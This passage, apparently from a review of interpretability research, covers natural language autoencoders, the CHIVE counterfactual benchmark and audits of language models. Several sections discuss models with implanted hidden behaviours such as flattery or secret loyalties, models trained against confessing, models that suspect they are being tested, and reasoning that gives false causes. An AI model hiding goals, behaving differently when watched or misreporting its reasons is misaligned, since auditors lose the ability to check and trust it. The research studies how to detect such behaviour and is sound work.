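| Claims contradicted or unsupported by the text | Anthropic's release | Retrained with the original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
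| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for predictions as those from the original method, and had fewer writing errors. But most of their claims still had no support in the text.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to correct the claims directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a language model to check claims against the text, rewarding those it could verify and penalising false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made false claims easy to avoid. The reward also can't cover claims about the studied model's own processing, since the text doesn't show whether they are true.

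### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Some researchers doubt that reconstruction can test an explanation at all. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that the description could still be wrong about what the activation does. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentioned. The wrong king could still help the reconstructor get close to the original activation, because texts about the same dynasty probably produce similar activations.

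Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on one released NLA. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn the right description and a rival into vectors, then checked which vector was closer to the real activation. The right description's vector was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the rival was a copy of the right description with one claim made false, the original's vector was closer only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

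The 60.2% comes from a sample of 35 and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the difference from guessing could be due to chance. The experiment also treated the NLA's original description as true. If most of that description's claims were already unsupported, as Lek and colleagues' results suggest, adding one more false claim may not have made it much worse. Denamganaï recommends training NLAs to distinguish true descriptions from similar false ones, but has not tested this.

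Changing the model's activations provides stronger evidence, because it tests whether the content of a description affects what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's activation. When they added the difference at sufficient strength, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line in "mouse" or "house", although the method worked cleanly only about half the time.

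In a second experiment, the researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations. After this change, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edited words did not include the new answer, so the change can't have worked simply by making a particular number more likely.

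Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced Claude's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but say that it could equally represent the prompt's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Editing the description would have the same effect in all three cases.

The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's most prominent use of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions indicated such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These signs tended to decrease when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld point out that this would also happen if the activations only registered that a prompt looked artificial. The difference may not matter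 much to an auditor comparing two tests, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the model behaved well because it believed it was being watched.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could explain why a model gave an answer. They marked a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and collected the cases in which Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly. They then removed the mark to see whether it had changed the answer. A language model judged, from an NLA description alone, whether the mark had influenced Qwen.

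Performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training. Adding activations from more layers and earlier words to the NLA's input didn't help either, although these changes improved most of the other scores. On some other tests, such as naming the method Qwen might have used to solve a maths problem, performance fell with longer training even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. This would fit the results of CHIVE, a broader test of whether such tools help predict a model's behaviour.

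## CHIVE: testing whether explanations predict behaviour

CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, is an automated procedure that finds odd behaviour in a language model and then tests edits to the prompt to find the cause. Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks introduced it in August 2026 in *Would this change your answer?* They used it to test whether activation oracles, NLAs and a related tool help predict what a model will do.

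Planted-hint tests cover only causes that the experimenter has chosen. CHIVE instead starts mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, where nobody knows the cause in advance. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour and stays fixed from then on.
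3. Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and compares how often the behaviour occurs. It typically runs 10 to 15 of these experiments, and a third model does the counting by applying the fixed question to every answer.
4. Opus scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation. CHIVE keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

An investigation costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the target model.

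### A misread function

In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum, that takes two inputs, max and min. It picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. When max is 10 and min is 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses contained this kind of mistake.

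Opus renamed the inputs to a and b without changing the calculation. The mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names seem to have misled Gemma into treating max as the upper limit. Further edits tested this explanation and some alternatives.

To turn such experiments into test questions, the researchers write *counterfactual claims*. Each claim asserts that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label it true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. The wide gap is sensible because two sets of 30 responses can easily differ by 10 points by chance. Applied to the randomNum experiments, the thresholds give these labels:

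| Edit | Responses with the mistake | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | – |
| Rename the inputs a and b | 3% | −83 | True |
| Rename them multiplier and offset | 10% | −77 | True |
| Rename them upper and lower | 57% | −30 | Discarded |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | −43 | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what the inputs do | 73% | −13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False |

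Opus also wrote up its conclusions. It marked as refuted the idea that Gemma had noticed a bug and was avoiding mentioning it. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, which could mean that the idea was partly right or that Gemma checked the code more carefully. The researchers expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured outcomes as correct answers.

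They also removed claims with vague causes, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Other filters removed edits that changed several things at once or had effects that did not recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, half or nearly half of them false. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each began as a hypothesis that Opus selected as worth testing.

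### Three tools and no improvement

In the main test, a predictor (Claude Opus 4.8) read a transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, which answered its questions; an NLA, which gave descriptions at up to 32 positions per call; or a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder breaks an activation into a few active components from a large learned set, each with a short label describing the kind of text that activates it.

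The researchers repeated the Gemma test with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The scores below show how often a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
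| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The tools did not help Opus with Qwen3-8B either.

To find a setting that worked, the researchers varied the number of calls and positions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. They also restored the claims they had filtered out. None of these changes improved the results.

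The result was the same when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, although the transcripts were then more informative and the score without tools rose to 0.87. This reasoning could still mislead a reader. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time and gave the show's popularity as a reason. When the show was last on the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

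### Why the descriptions added so little

The tools did change some of the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these reversals were to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Overall, its accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

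One likely reason is that NLA descriptions rarely connect a cause to its effect. In a sample of 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, a language-model judge found an explicit causal statement for only three, or 0.6%. Choosing better positions would not have helped much, since the figure was only 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions for every position in the transcript.

The descriptions usually mentioned the behaviour and the feature the edit targeted, but both were already in the transcript the predictor had. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001.

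When no cause was stated, the predictor often had to draw conclusions from what the descriptions left out. In one case, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that stressing the need for natural-language replies would change the recommendation. The NLA descriptions contained no sign that Gemma had registered MiniLM's limitation, so Opus correctly predicted that the reminder would not help.

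In another case, Gemma had to write an introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a story about secret charitable giving. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity. Opus wrongly lowered its estimate of the chance that the word mattered, because the description at "Crew" didn't mention giving.

A description can also suggest a convincing but wrong cause. Gemma once looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" when the user had not named a channel. Changing the default setting of an unrelated tool showed that Gemma had copied the name from there. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers. Opus slightly favoured the right answer before reading the descriptions, then switched to the wrong one.

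### Why the tools do better with implanted secrets

All three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with implanted secrets. In Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word test, for example, the useful information was missing from the prompt, so an auditor could look in the activations for a concept that the prompt didn't explain. The cause of a CHIVE behaviour, by contrast, is usually something in the prompt, such as a variable name, and it is hard to tell which of the many visible features matters.

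Training may also make implanted secrets unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt was about something else. An auditing agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models.

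Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to their narrow data, and found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces. Overfitting to narrow data can't explain all of the oracle's success, because the models in the secret-word test were fine-tuned on data that was 90% ordinary chat.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They used several methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tried to match how often the models showed each quirk. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. The tools generally worked best when the researchers could compare a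 model with its original version, which often isn't possible for a behaviour that arose during ordinary training.

Even with implanted behaviours, the benefit of looking inside a model can be small. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. For models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing, tools that read or altered internal states raised an auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For those that learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The best method in the benchmark used a helper model to write many text openings for the target to continue, without examining the target's internal states. With this method the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% using ordinary chat.

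The earlier successes depended on the kind of secret and on how the model had learned it, so CHIVE's result contradicts them less than it first seems to.

### What a read-only test can't settle

The predictor could read the target model's activations but could not change them or edit the prompt, because either would have let it run the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict, or something close to it. This rule excludes the strongest evidence for NLAs, which comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Claude's answers by editing a description.

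It also means nobody knows the highest possible score, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the edit. The researchers did not test methods that trace how one internal feature influences another, like the one used to find Claude's two routes for adding numbers. They suggest that activations alone may not contain the causal link, or that current tools fail to extract it.

Anyone who can run the target model can answer a CHIVE question directly, so doing well on CHIVE would not by itself make a tool useful. The researchers treat CHIVE as a stand-in for questions nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. In a commentary in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Marks calls CHIVE a fair test and says the result made him think less of the tools. But he expects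 them to be most useful where behavioural experiments are impractical. For instance, it would be very hard to build a realistic test that gives a model a chance to kill someone.

That hope is reasonable, but CHIVE provides no evidence for it. If a tool can't pick out the cause of a simple coding mistake, its account of a harder case needs other support. The researchers say in their announcement of *Would this change your answer?* that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence". They apply this to Anthropic's own system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Most case studies in those reports don't compare the tools' results with those of someone who only read the transcript, so it is hard to tell what the tools added.

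*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites the negative result but argues that activation methods can still complement a model's written reasoning by identifying the internal representations through which a change has its effect. The paper's evidence comes from one setting and one kind of change.

Another defence of NLAs is that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. The CHIVE researchers checked this using four case studies from the NLA paper, including the one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five guesses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. For the switch into Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty translated training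 data as its first guess nine times out of ten. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if good guesses are easy to get, a tool is more valuable for showing which guess is right, and the tools did not help with that.

All four CHIVE researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and Ong, Kantamneni and Marks had also worked on NLAs. They knew how to use the tools and had reason to want them to succeed, which makes the negative result more convincing. For the same reason, their view that the tools remain valuable elsewhere deserves some caution.

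### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts and a counterfactual claim, and trained it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B was trained on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations of itself, so its improvement can't be due to copying a stronger model.

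They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. The question was whether removing the hint would change the model's answer, and the right response was yes in half of the cases. The published error rates imply these accuracies:

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
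| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, so its 50% accuracy reflects no ability to tell the cases apart. The larger model rarely answered yes even after training, so its accuracy understates how well it could rank the cases by likelihood.

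The training also substantially improved both models' scores on new CHIVE investigations, including some built from simulated risky situations instead of real conversations. Both came within 0.03 of Opus's score. With the filtered-out claims included, they did slightly better than Opus, mainly on behaviours with vague causes.

The models may have learned which kinds of edit tend to matter, rather than how to observe themselves. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on the data about Llama, likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The researchers suggest that any advantage from privileged access might appear only with more data.

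A yes-or-no answer about a proposed edit is of limited use, since the user could run the edit instead. An open explanation could reveal a cause the user had not considered, so the researchers also trained the models on reports written by Opus or the larger Qwen. On the hint questions, the larger model's accuracy at identifying when the hint had mattered rose from 59% to 68%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. When the hint was a user's opinion, Qwen3-8B went from almost never naming the hint as a cause to naming it in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of those where it had not.

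The researchers also gave the explanations to five other language models and had them predict the outcomes of new edits. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

Mayne and colleagues had found that self-explanations help with prediction. The CHIVE researchers think the results may differ because of the tasks. Mayne and colleagues had models explain classifications of structured records, while CHIVE selects for surprising behaviour in open-ended conversations. People may be especially likely to ask for an explanation after a surprising answer, so CHIVE's less encouraging result may be closer to ordinary use.
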